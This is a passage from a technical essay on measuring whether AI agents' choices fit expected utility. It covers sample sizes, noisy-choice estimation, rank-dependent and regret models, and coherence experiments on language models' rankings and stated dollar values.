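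Suppose a model picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, which average to 0.90, or a 71% preference for X. Averaging the percentages themselves gives 65%, which understates the preference. If the model picks the same option in every sampled answer, the log-odds are infinite. Adding 0.5 to each option's count avoids this.

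The formula assumes that the bias, b, is the same size for every question, so we should check whether it stays roughly constant. We can also measure b directly by offering the same option under both labels, since any departure from 50% must then come from the presentation. The first option is usually also labelled A, so to separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, we have to vary both, which takes four versions of each question.

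### How many trials a weak preference needs

If an agent picks X in 6 trials out of 10, it might prefer X or it might be indifferent. Suppose we want at most a 5% chance of finding a preference in an indifferent agent, and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of strength p. The usual approximation for the number of independent trials is

n = [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½)]².

For p = 0.6 the numerator is 1.39 and the denominator is 0.1, which gives 194 trials. The number falls quickly for stronger preferences:

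| How often the agent picks X | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials. This makes the last few questions of a binary search especially expensive.

Showing that an agent is incoherent also takes many trials. To show that it violates double cancellation, we have to establish three preferences at once. If all three are 60% preferences and each gets 194 trials, we have an 80% chance of detecting each one, but only a 51% chance (0.8³) of detecting all three. Raising that to 80% takes about 290 trials per question, or 870 in total. Noise can also cause false alarms. If an agent were indifferent in all 35 questions about six outcomes, it would probably still appear to have a preference in one or two of them.

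### Wording effects survive repetition

These figures allow only for sampling noise. A model may also consistently favour X under one wording and Y under another, and repeating a single wording will never reveal this. At a temperature of zero, even a nearly indifferent model could give the same answer 194 times.

Suppose a model picks X 60% of the time on average across many reasonable wordings, but the figure varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Here is the typical error in our estimate of that average after 200 queries:

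| Design | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 200 times | 11 points |
| 20 wordings, 10 times each | 4 points |
| 200 wordings, once each | 3.5 points |

So 194 trials are enough only if each trial uses a new wording. Reading the exact token probabilities removes the sampling noise but not the wording effect, so a single exact reading can still be 10 points off.

The average depends on which wordings the experimenter considers reasonable. If the model prefers X under half of them and Y under the other half, an average near 50% would make it look indifferent, even though its preference changes with the wording. We should therefore report both the average and how much the results vary between wordings.

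### Recovering utilities from noisy choices

Chen and Liu's method estimates the agent's utilities and its level of noise together. The prizes are sums of money between zero and some maximum, and the utilities of those two sums are set at 0 and 1. Chen and Liu assume that

- the agent's value for a gamble is its expected utility plus a Gumbel error of scale σ, and the errors are independent of the gambles and of each other;
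- utility never falls as the sum rises, its slope never exceeds a chosen limit, and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, so the agent is never risk seeking;
- σ is no smaller than a chosen minimum.

For question k, let Dₖ be the expected utility of the gamble that the agent chose minus the expected utility of the one it rejected. The estimate is the utility function and the σ that maximise

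−Σₖ log(1 + exp(−Dₖ/σ)).

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the logit model assigns to the agent's actual answers. It depends only on the utilities of the prizes in the questions, so the number of unknowns is finite. Dividing these utilities by σ makes estimating them a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Chen and Liu then fill in the rest of the utility curve by drawing straight lines between the estimated points.

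In the holiday example, suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Amsterdam 88% of the time, and Bangkok over a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. Since Cardiff and Amsterdam are one unit of utility apart, 1/σ ≈ 2. The choice involving Bangkok gives (u(Bangkok) − ½)/σ ≈ 0.5, so u(Bangkok) ≈ 0.75.

Without noise, a coin toss could only show which half of the scale Bangkok was in. The extra precision comes from assuming that the gamble scale and the frequency scale are the same, and that errors are equally large for cities and tosses. If that assumption is false, 0.75 is the wrong answer, and we can't detect the mistake from two answers because two unknowns will fit them perfectly. We would have to ask more questions, such as whether she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff.

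Chen and Liu prove that the estimated utilities of the prizes are unique if the questions include enough different comparisons and the estimate of σ is finite. They also prove an upper limit on the error in u/σ that holds with high probability. For a fixed mix of questions, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of choices, so halving it takes four times as many choices.

The limit is too loose for planning an experiment. It includes a factor of 2 + 2·exp(2/σ), calculated at the smallest permitted σ. If the smallest permitted σ is 0.2, which allows an agent to pick the best prize over the worst 99.3% of the time, the factor is about 44,000. Simulating an agent would give a more realistic estimate of how many questions to ask.

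If some permitted utility function fits every answer, the estimate of σ falls to the minimum set by the analyst, so how noisy the agent appears depends on that setting. If no permitted function gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimate of σ is infinite, as if the agent were choosing at random.

Before using this method on an AI agent, we would have to correct for order effects and vary the wording, because errors that share a wording effect are not independent. We should also drop the assumption about risk, as Chen and Liu's method allows. Otherwise, the method would treat a consistently risk-seeking agent's preferences as errors.

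## What each failed test says about the agent

If an agent's choices between fifty-fifty gambles are incoherent and reflect its real preferences, the agent isn't maximising expected utility. But an agent can pass every test with these gambles and still violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the tests only involve probabilities of one half.

Suppose an agent has the utility function u(x) = √x and treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%. It weights the two sides of a fair coin equally, so its choices between single coin tosses would not reveal the mistake. If we scale utility so that $0 is 0 and $100 is 1, an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function would value a 1% chance of $100 at 0.01, the same as one cent for certain. This agent values it at 0.05, the same as 25 cents for certain.

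### Closing the gap with nested coin flips

We can close the gap if the agent treats a sequence of coin flips as one gamble with the right overall probabilities. Let A be the best outcome, C the worst, and B their utility midpoint, so that B ~ ½A + ½C. By independence, the agent must value a toss between A and B as much as a gamble in which heads gives A and tails leads to a second toss between A and C. That gamble gives A with probability ¾ and C otherwise, so the agent values an outcome that halving places at ¾ as much as a ¾ chance of A. Three flips give every multiple of 1/8, and seven give every multiple of 1/128.

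Continuity determines the values of the other probabilities. A 1% chance lies between 1/128 and 1/64, so its value must lie between 0.008 and 0.016, and more flips narrow this range toward 0.01. The agent that values it at 0.05 must therefore either misjudge long sequences of flips or value six heads in a row differently from a stated 1/64 chance.

Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved the general result in 1953. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, states it for an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. Such an agent's preferences fit expected utility at every probability if, whenever it is indifferent between two lotteries, it stays indifferent after we mix each of them half and half with the same third lottery. The list of outcomes can be finite because we mix lotteries, whereas Debreu mixes only sure outcomes.

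We can't drop continuity, though. Ozbek constructs an agent that compares expected utilities and then breaks some ties according to which irrational number separates two probabilities. No utility function represents this agent's preferences, yet it passes every fifty-fifty test of independence, and an experimenter who only uses fractions as probabilities would never detect the tie-breaking.

Treating a sequence of flips as one gamble is a bigger assumption. It requires indifference between formally equivalent gambles. In *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, Luce identifies four principles behind expected utility and considers this one the least plausible. We can test it by offering the agent a choice between a stated 25% chance of A and a gamble that gives A if two coin flips both land heads.

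### An agent that gives the better prize less weight

In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the weight of a prize depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in the gamble, as well as on its probability. A function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, converts probabilities into weights. If x is better than y, a gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise has the value

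w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y).

When there are more than two prizes, the weight of each one is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p.

Suppose we rerun the halving procedure on an agent with u(x) = √x and w(½) = 0.4. A toss between $100 and $0 is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 in utility, so its certainty equivalent is $16 instead of $25. A toss between $0 and $16 is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so its certainty equivalent is $2.56. A toss between $16 and $100 is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so its certainty equivalent is $40.96.

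The analyst gives these three sums utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, when their true utilities are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.64. The analyst can't detect the error until the check, a toss between $2.56 and $40.96. If the assigned utilities were right, the toss would have a certainty equivalent of $16. But its utility to this agent is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, so its certainty equivalent is $12.39.

The same calculation works for any weight w on the better prize. The first midpoint has a true utility of w, and the amount found by the check has a true utility of 3w² − 2w³. The two are equal only if w is 0, ½ or 1. The check comes out below the first midpoint if the agent underweights the better prize, and above it if the agent overweights it. But small distortions are hard to detect. With a weight of 0.48, the check gives $22.09 instead of $23.04, and the searches could easily be off by that much.

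The trade-off method still works, as Wakker and Deneffe intended. With the same reference prizes as before and a starting amount of $25, this agent's answers give $42.25 and then $64, and the two steps are equal in utility.

We can then use this scale to measure the weight. The agent values a toss between $25 and $64 as much as $38.44 for certain. If we draw a straight line between the utilities of $25 and $42.25, the utility of $38.44 is 39% of the way from the utility of $25 to that of $64. This estimate is close to the true weight of 0.4, and a scale with smaller steps would bring it closer.

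This agent also violates double cancellation. Take prizes with these utilities:

a₁ = 5, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 9.5, b₁ = 9.5, b₂ = 3.5, b₃ = 15.

- It prefers (a₁, b₂), worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 4.1, to (a₂, b₁), worth 3.8.
- It prefers (a₂, b₃), worth 6, to (a₃, b₂), worth 5.9.
- It prefers (a₃, b₁), worth 9.5, to (a₁, b₃), worth 9.

Double cancellation requires the opposite answer to the last question. The agent prefers $90.25 for certain to a coin toss between $25 and $225, but an expected-utility maximiser that made the agent's other two choices would prefer the toss.

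The cause is a change in weights. In the first two comparisons, the prizes that don't cancel are the better ones, which have weight 0.4. Adding these comparisons gives 0.4(5 + 15) > 0.4(9.5 + 9.5), or 8 > 7.6. In the last comparison, one prize on each side takes the larger weight of 0.6. This adds 1 to the left and 1.9 to the right, which reverses the inequality to 9 < 9.5.

The second preference has a margin of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 15, so a noisy agent would show it barely more than half the time. The midpoint check is off by about 5% of its scale, which makes this agent's failure much easier to detect.

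### Other reasons for an answer of $16

A certainty equivalent of $16 for a toss between $100 and nothing could have several causes. Here are five agents with the utility function √x, and the sure sums at which they would value three gambles:

| Agent | $100 on heads, $0 on tails | $0 on heads, $100 on tails | $25 on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | $25 | $25 | $25 |
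| Gives the better prize a weight of 0.4 | $16 | $16 | $25 |
| Thinks heads has a 60% chance | $36 | $16 | $25 |
| Thinks there is a 20% chance of getting nothing, however the coin lands | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| Values sure sums 25% more than the same sums in a gamble | $16 | $16 | $25 |

An agent that doubts the coin is fair gives extra weight to one face, so swapping the prizes between heads and tails changes how much it values the gamble. An agent that distrusts the experimenter values a gamble that pays $25 on both sides less than a sure $25. Such distrust is quite likely in a language model, which may have good reason to doubt that anyone will toss a coin or pay out.

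The second and fifth agents look the same in the table, so we have to compare tosses with other tosses to tell them apart. The violation of double cancellation above includes a sure $90.25, so an agent that overvalues certainty could also produce it. If we lower b₁ slightly, to a utility of 9.4, the last comparison is between a toss for $90.25 or $88.36 and a toss for $25 or $225. The rank-dependent agent still violates double cancellation, but an agent that only overvalues sure sums has no reason to.

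Köbberling and Wakker give a more general diagnosis based on the trade-off method. If an agent's trade-offs are consistent when the same side of the coin has the better prize in every gamble, but inconsistent when the better side changes between gambles, the agent fits a rank-dependent model. If its trade-offs are inconsistent even when the better side stays the same, but only when a side brings a gain in one gamble and a loss in another, the agent fits prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently.

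Coin tosses can't distinguish between some theories. In Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, an agent gives extra weight to any prize below the gamble's certainty equivalent. If the extra weight is 50%, the better and worse prizes in a coin toss are weighted 1 to 1.5, or 0.4 and 0.6. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) points out that rank-dependence and disappointment aversion always take the same form when there are two equally likely results.

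A gamble with four equally likely tickets can distinguish the two agents. One ticket pays $100, two pay $16 and one pays nothing. This is a half-and-half mixture of $16 and the toss between $100 and nothing, which both agents value at $16. The disappointment-averse agent also values the mixture at $16, but the rank-dependent agent generally doesn't. If its weights are w(¼) = 0.2 and w(¾) = 0.6, the mixture has a utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6, equivalent to $12.96.

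### The Allais pattern

The most famous failure of expected utility involves probabilities other than one half. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) discusses a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Given a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 82% of people took the certain 3,000. Given a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 83% chose the 4,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both.

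Prospect theory can explain this. The weighting function that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated from people's choices gives an 80% chance a weight of only 0.70, while 25% and 20% chances get weights of 0.29 and 0.25. Moving from 80% to certainty therefore matters much more than moving from 20% to 25%. The same function gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.47. An agent with these weights shows the Allais pattern clearly, but on a scale from $0 to $100 its midpoint check would return about $23.20 instead of $24.60, so passing that check is weak evidence against the Allais pattern.

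We can also look for the pattern using only coins. The experimenter first offers a choice between $20 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The second choice is between a toss that pays $20 or nothing and a gamble that pays $100 only if two coins both land heads. An expected-utility maximiser takes the $20 option both times or neither time. The rank-dependent agent with w(½) = 0.4 and w(¼) = 0.2 takes the certain $20, which is worth √20 = 4.47 to it, over the toss for $100, worth 0.4 × √100 = 4. It then chooses the two-coin gamble, worth 2, over the toss for $20, worth 1.79.

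However, if the agent works through the two flips one at a time, it values a single head at 4 and two heads at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so it chooses the toss for $20 and shows no Allais pattern. The midpoint check would still show that it is not an expected-utility maximiser. The experimenter should therefore present the two flips both as a sequence and as four equally likely tickets.

The choice of prizes also affects the result of an Allais test. The usual Allais pattern was far more common than its reverse in earlier experiments, according to the majority test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend. In a newer study with different sums and probabilities, the two were equally common by the same test, at 10% each. Earlier experimenters had mostly used a narrow range of questions that made the pattern likely. An agent that passes an Allais test with arbitrary prizes may not have faced a question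 that could reveal the pattern.

### Cycles

To test for a cycle, we ask the agent to choose between each pair of three outcomes. If the answers form a cycle, we can't assign even ordinal utilities. But before we conclude that the agent has cyclic preferences, we should check that it gives the same answer each time we repeat a pair.

Dembo and colleagues studied this by having people divide a budget between three assets 50 times. Each asset had an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. Only 16.1% of subjects made choices consistent with any ranking. All the others contradicted themselves directly at least once, choosing one bundle over a second in one round and the second over the first in another. Stable but cyclic preferences can't explain such contradictions, but carelessness, changing tastes or missing preferences can.

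Another possible cause is regret, which makes a prize less attractive if the rejected option would have paid more. Suppose a die decides the results of three gambles:

| Die shows | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 3 or 4 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| 5 or 6 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Gamble 1 pays $10 less than gamble 2 on four faces of the die and $20 more on the other two. If missing out on $20 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $10, the agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, it prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. All three give the same chances of the same prizes, so an agent that felt no regret would be indifferent. Rolling a separate die for each gamble removes the cycle, because the two gambles in any pair then have the same chance of paying $10 more than the other, and the same chance of paying $20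 more.

### Missing preferences

An agent that picks A over B half the time might value them equally, or it might not rank them at all. Forced choice can't distinguish these cases directly, but philosophers do so by improving A slightly and asking again. An agent that valued the two equally should now pick the improved A, while one that didn't rank them may still pick each about half the time.

Suppose an agent can either summarise a report or debug a program, and it picks the summary at least half the time. We improve the summary task by adding ten minutes of computing time, and the agent picks the improved version over the plain one 95% of the time. By strong stochastic transitivity, it should then pick the improved summary over debugging at least 95% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, a single scale with the usual kind of noise can't account for its choices.

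This test needs few questions because the two figures are so far apart. Suppose we ask 20 times and reject a common scale if the agent picks the improved summary 15 times or fewer. We would wrongly reject a common scale only 0.3% of the time if the agent's true rate were 95%, and fail to reject it about 2% of the time if the true rate were 55%.

The comparison between the two summaries also rules out an agent that always picks the first option, since that agent would pick each summary 50% of the time. It doesn't rule out an agent that has a complete ranking but finds summaries easy to compare with each other and hard to compare with debugging. Savage's boy might lack a complete ranking, or he might have one and find the pony hard to compare with the two bicycles. We can still measure how large the problem is by improving the summary until the agent reliably picks it over debugging, then making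 it worse until the agent reliably picks debugging.

If an agent satisfies independence and a strong form of continuity but not completeness, we can represent its preferences with a set of utility functions. It prefers one lottery to another only when every function in the set agrees. We should then report a range for each outcome, such as 0.4 to 0.6, because the agent has no single utility for it. Ozbek credits the representation result to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells and to later work by Juan Dubra and others.

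### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

An agent that refuses even the smallest chance of a disaster, whatever the reward, violates continuity but can still satisfy the other three axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) recounts that Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 how such agents choose. Each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one, and the agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first utility on the list. If those are equal, it compares the expected values of the second, and so on. This is called a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way.

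Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad. The agent first minimises the probability of that outcome, and maximises expected reward only among equally safe options. In their example, an agent with four moves gives up a large reward because the route to it is riskier, but chooses the larger reward when both routes are equally risky.

In a halving experiment, the agent would choose $0 over a toss between the disaster and $100. This only shows that the disaster's utility is below −1, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. We can make the disaster less likely by having it happen only if a coin lands heads n times in a row, with $100 otherwise. If the agent still chooses $0, the disaster's utility is below −(2ⁿ − 1). With 20 flips, the bound is about −1 million.

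So our tests can't show that an agent treats a disaster as infinitely bad. Any finite set of choices that a lexicographic agent makes also fits an ordinary utility function that gives the disaster a large enough negative number, so those choices would pass the linear programming test. For practical purposes, the lexicographic agent and an agent with that utility function are the same down to the smallest risk we tested.

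For language models, a more important alternative explanation is that the model may refuse any option that mentions a disaster because training taught it to avoid the topic, without weighing probabilities. We can test this by making both options risky. A lexicographic agent prefers a 1% risk of disaster to a 2% risk, even if the riskier option has a larger reward, and takes the larger reward when the risks are equal. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a model that only reacts to the mention of a disaster.

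### Redescribing the outcomes

All these tests assume that the experimenter has described the outcomes in enough detail. In the Allais questions, "nothing" after turning down a certain 3,000 may be a different outcome from "nothing" after choosing between two long shots. If we count them as different, people's choices no longer violate independence.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) make this idea precise in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They define an outcome to include both what happened and what would have happened under the other options. They prove that an agent that maximises expected utility over these outcomes satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, even though it may violate them if outcomes include only what happened.

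One example is a judge who has to decide whether to release a defendant or set bail. Suppose that 5/6 of defendants would stay out of trouble if released, 6/7 would with bail, and the two outcomes are independent. Bail then prevents an arrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who considers causing an arrest twice as bad as failing to prevent one will release the defendant, despite the higher arrest rate. If we record only whether there was an arrest, the judge appears to prefer the worse lottery.

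Redescribing the outcomes can make any choices coherent. If "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" count as different outcomes, a cycle between A, B and C is no longer a cycle. But if every outcome is described this way, no outcome appears in two questions, so the agent can't contradict itself and we can't predict anything from its choices.

We can accept a redescription if it makes new predictions that could turn out false. Koch and colleagues show that a formula for regret can explain the Allais pattern when the draws for the two options are independent. The utility of winning y when the other option would have paid z is y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)), where λ sets how quickly regret grows. Suppose instead that a single draw from 100 tickets decides both options. Tickets 1 to 20 pay 4,000 under one option, and tickets 1 to 25 pay 3,000 under the other. With λ = 0.003, the formula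 gives the 4,000 option a value of about 395 and the 3,000 option about 746, so the Allais pattern should disappear. Rank-dependent utility predicts that sharing the tickets makes no difference. An experimenter can run both versions to find out which explanation is better.

An experimenter testing an AI agent should fix the description of the outcomes before seeing any answers, and add details only if they also improve predictions of other choices.

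### Changes of wording

An agent may also give different answers when we describe the same outcomes in different words. If it does, we don't yet have a preference to which we can apply the four axioms, because they apply to preferences between lotteries and not between sentences. The different answers therefore don't violate any of the axioms.

The other possibility is that the wording carried information. A model told that a medicine "helps 90% of patients" may reasonably guess that the speaker recommends it, and one told that it "fails 10% of patients" may guess the opposite. Stating both figures in both versions removes most of this difference.

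Köbberling and Wakker suspect that basic failures like these, along with cycles, account for more of people's departures from expected utility than violations of independence do. Dembo and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured how much of each subject's budget they would have to ignore to make the subject's choices consistent. When they ignored up to 5% of the budget, 63% of subjects were consistent with some ranking, 28% with a ranking that never favours a gamble with uniformly worse chances, and 16% with expected utility. So 72% failed on ranking or on choosing clearly worse gambles, and only another 12% passed both of those tests but failed expected utility.

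It makes sense to test first whether an AI agent's choices stay the same when the question is reworded, then whether it makes obvious mistakes, such as preferring a toss between $50 and $20 to one between $50 and $30, then whether its preferences form cycles, and only then whether they satisfy double cancellation. If the agent fails an early test, we can't learn much about how it handles risk from a later failure.

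### Nearly coherent agents

No real agent will pass all these tests exactly, but Chambers and Echenique prove that failures don't make a utility scale useless if they are small everywhere.

Suppose an agent values B as much as a 64% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and values C as much as a 30% chance. If it maximises expected utility, it should value a fifty-fifty gamble between B and C as much as a 47% chance. If it answers 45%, the error is 0.02. Let ε be an upper limit on such errors for all pairs of lotteries and all mixing probabilities. We assume that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that the best and worst lotteries are sure outcomes, and that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome.

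There is then a function u that represents the agent's actual preferences and an expected-utility function ℓ that is close to it. Both range from 0 to 1 and give every sure outcome the same value. For a lottery with k possible prizes, they differ by less than (k − 1)ε. If ε is 0.02, they differ by less than 0.02 for coin tosses and less than 0.06 for lotteries over four tasks.

This lets us predict the agent's choices except when the options are close in value. If ℓ gives one coin toss a value at least 0.04 higher than another, the agent must prefer the first, since each value is off by less than 0.02. If one option is a sure outcome, a difference of 0.02 is enough.

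The limit on the difference depends on which axiom we test. Chambers and Echenique also consider an agent that nearly satisfies independence, meaning that whenever a mixture breaks an indifference, changing the mixing probability by less than ε would restore it. The limit is then n²ε for n outcomes. With four outcomes and an ε of 0.02, this is 0.32, about a third of the whole scale, so it guarantees very little.

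Another of their theorems uses only fifty-fifty averages. It applies to payments that depend on uncertain events, for an agent with no aversion to known risks. Suppose that when we average two such sets of payments, the agent's valuation of the result is always within ε dollars of the average of its two valuations. Then some set of probabilities predicts every valuation to within 2ε dollars, however many events there are. The proof repeatedly doubles the stakes, and the errors of ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on add up to 2ε. Because of this doubling, the proof requires the agent to remain nearly consistent even when the stakes are enormous.

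In all these cases, ε is hard to find because it has to cover lotteries we haven't tested. In the prospect-theory model of the Allais choices, raising the 25% chance of 3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the contradiction. An experimenter who tried only those four lotteries might conclude that the agent was within 0.02 of expected utility. But the same model gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.70, which is an error of 0.10, five times as large.

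## Coherence tests on language models

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether one utility function can describe a language model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function can reproduce the dollar values models state. Both conclusions can be right because the teams tested different conditions. Most models rank outcomes consistently, but how strongly they prefer one outcome to another depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks. We know much less about how models value gambles.

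### Consistent rankings

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues put 8,965 of them to each of 23 language models, twenty times per pair, for about 179,000 answers per model. They chose the pairs as they went along, favouring those whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average utility and noise level.

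For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of the pairs held back from fitting, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle in about 2.5% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 33% for the random answers. Accuracy was generally higher for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so this trend may be a better guide to current models than the individual scores are.

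This is good evidence that the larger models have a ranking, but a coarse ranking would be enough to produce the same result. Suppose an agent sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal grades, always picked the outcome with the higher grade, and tossed a coin to break ties. Two outcomes chosen at random would share a grade about one time in six. An analyst who knew the grades would predict half of those choices wrong and all the others right, for an accuracy of about 92%. To build a utility scale from fifty-fifty gambles, we need an agent that makes much finer distinctions.

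A good fit doesn't establish a frequency scale either. Because each outcome has its own noise level, the fitted model can accommodate choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, outcomes A, B and C might have average utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, with a noise standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The formula then predicts that the agent will pick A over B 54% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 72% of the time. If choice frequencies measured differences in utility, the last figure would have to be at least 92%. So the 92.0% accuracy supports a ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't show that equal differences in fitted utility mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

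Buchanan and Foster tested a narrower set of outcomes. They combined 17 expected returns, from 2% to 18%, with 10 standard deviations, from 10% to 55%, to make 170 portfolios. None of their 12 models reasoned before answering. Whenever one portfolio in a pair had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, every model favoured it.

The transitivity test used sets of three portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. The score was the percentage of sets in which it also preferred the first to the third. A model that chose at random between the first and third would score 50%. Four models scored 100% and seven others scored at least 95.7%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored 85.7%, so it preferred the third portfolio to the first in about one in seven sets.

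Two of the other indices share their names with axioms but test something weaker. The completeness index measures how often a model replies with one of the labels, which Llama 3.1 (70B) failed to do about a quarter of the time. The continuity index tests whether a model's preference switches as a portfolio improves in small steps from clearly worse than a reference portfolio to clearly better. A model that ranks the two end points correctly will almost always pass, and all twelve models did. The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom is about mixing lotteries with different probabilities, which this test doesn't involve.

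### Unstable strengths of preference

Models do much worse when a test depends on how strongly they prefer something. Buchanan and Foster offered models the same portfolio as both option A and option B. Their index is 1 if a model picks each label equally often and 0 if it always picks the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

Mazeika and colleagues found the same habit and interpreted it as indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picked the car in both orders. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models, as we would expect if models always pick A when they are indifferent.

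But averaging would help just as much if the model had a slight preference and a stronger bias towards A. An agent that prefers more money to less can be exactly indifferent at only one sum, so we could raise and lower the $3,000 in small steps and record the range over which GPT-4o still picks A in both orders. Indifference is a fair description if that range is a few dollars wide, but if it is a few thousand dollars wide, either the bias is large or the model doesn't have a precise exchange rate between money and cars.

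Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals in return and in risk. Adding it should not affect the odds of choosing one original over the other, a condition they call independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent could satisfy this condition and violate the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries, or vice versa. Their index is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, a Google model, to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, and they describe this as the weakest result across the models.

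However, the index flatters indecisive models. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much an extra percentage point of expected return adds to each model's log-odds. For Gemma 4 it adds 1.48, and for Llama 3.1 (8B) only 0.039, so that even ten extra points of return would raise Llama's preference from 50% to just 60%. Nothing moves Llama's odds very much, including an irrelevant option. If we convert each index back into a change in log-odds and divide by the model's own sensitivity to return, we get a rough measure of how much extra return the irrelevant option is worth:

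| Model | Index | Odds change by a factor of | Same effect as extra return of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15.4 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2 | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1 | 6.6 points |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1 | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4 | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.1 points |

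By this measure, Gemma 4 goes from the worst of the seven models to the best, and Llama 3.1 (8B) goes from the best to the second worst. The conversion is approximate because each index is an average over many questions. Still, a shift of two to seven points is large when the returns offered range only from 2% to 18%.

Training can reduce the problem. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen utility function, once with almost no risk aversion and once with a moderate amount. The risk aversion they measured was within 13% of the first target and within 1.3% of the second. The irrelevant option had the same effect as 0.1 points of return in the first model and 0.6 points in the second, down from 4.1. But their index for the second model fell from 0.920 to 0.800, because the training also made the model far more decisive.

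Wording seems to matter less, at least for broad rankings. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels and inserted long software engineering logs before them. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But the outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. When outcomes differ that much, utilities can correlate strongly even if most of the close comparisons change with the wording. A search for a certainty equivalent depends on those close comparisons.

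### Stated dollar values

Ford and colleagues asked models for numbers instead of choices. They were interested in software that gives a model a written description of what a user wants, prompts it to estimate how much the user would pay for various things, and picks an option for the user. Such software assumes that the model's estimates all come from one utility function. Ford and colleagues tested this assumption on six models, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

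The tests used two types of question. An item question asks for the most the user would pay for one item. An exchange question describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to rise or fall to make the user indifferent between them.

Suppose a model answers that a user would pay up to $500 for flight X and up to $400 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $250, the user comes out $200 ahead with X and $150 ahead with Y. In the exchange question, the model should answer that Y would have to be $50 cheaper. If it answers that Y could cost $20 more, the two methods differ by $70 and disagree about which flight is the better deal. The pair of utilities that best fits all three answers still misses each one by about $23.

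Ford and colleagues use this leftover error, calculated over all the questions at once, as their main measure. They first average the repeated answers to each question. Repeating the questions more often reduces the error from random variation, but not the error from real inconsistency between answers to different questions.

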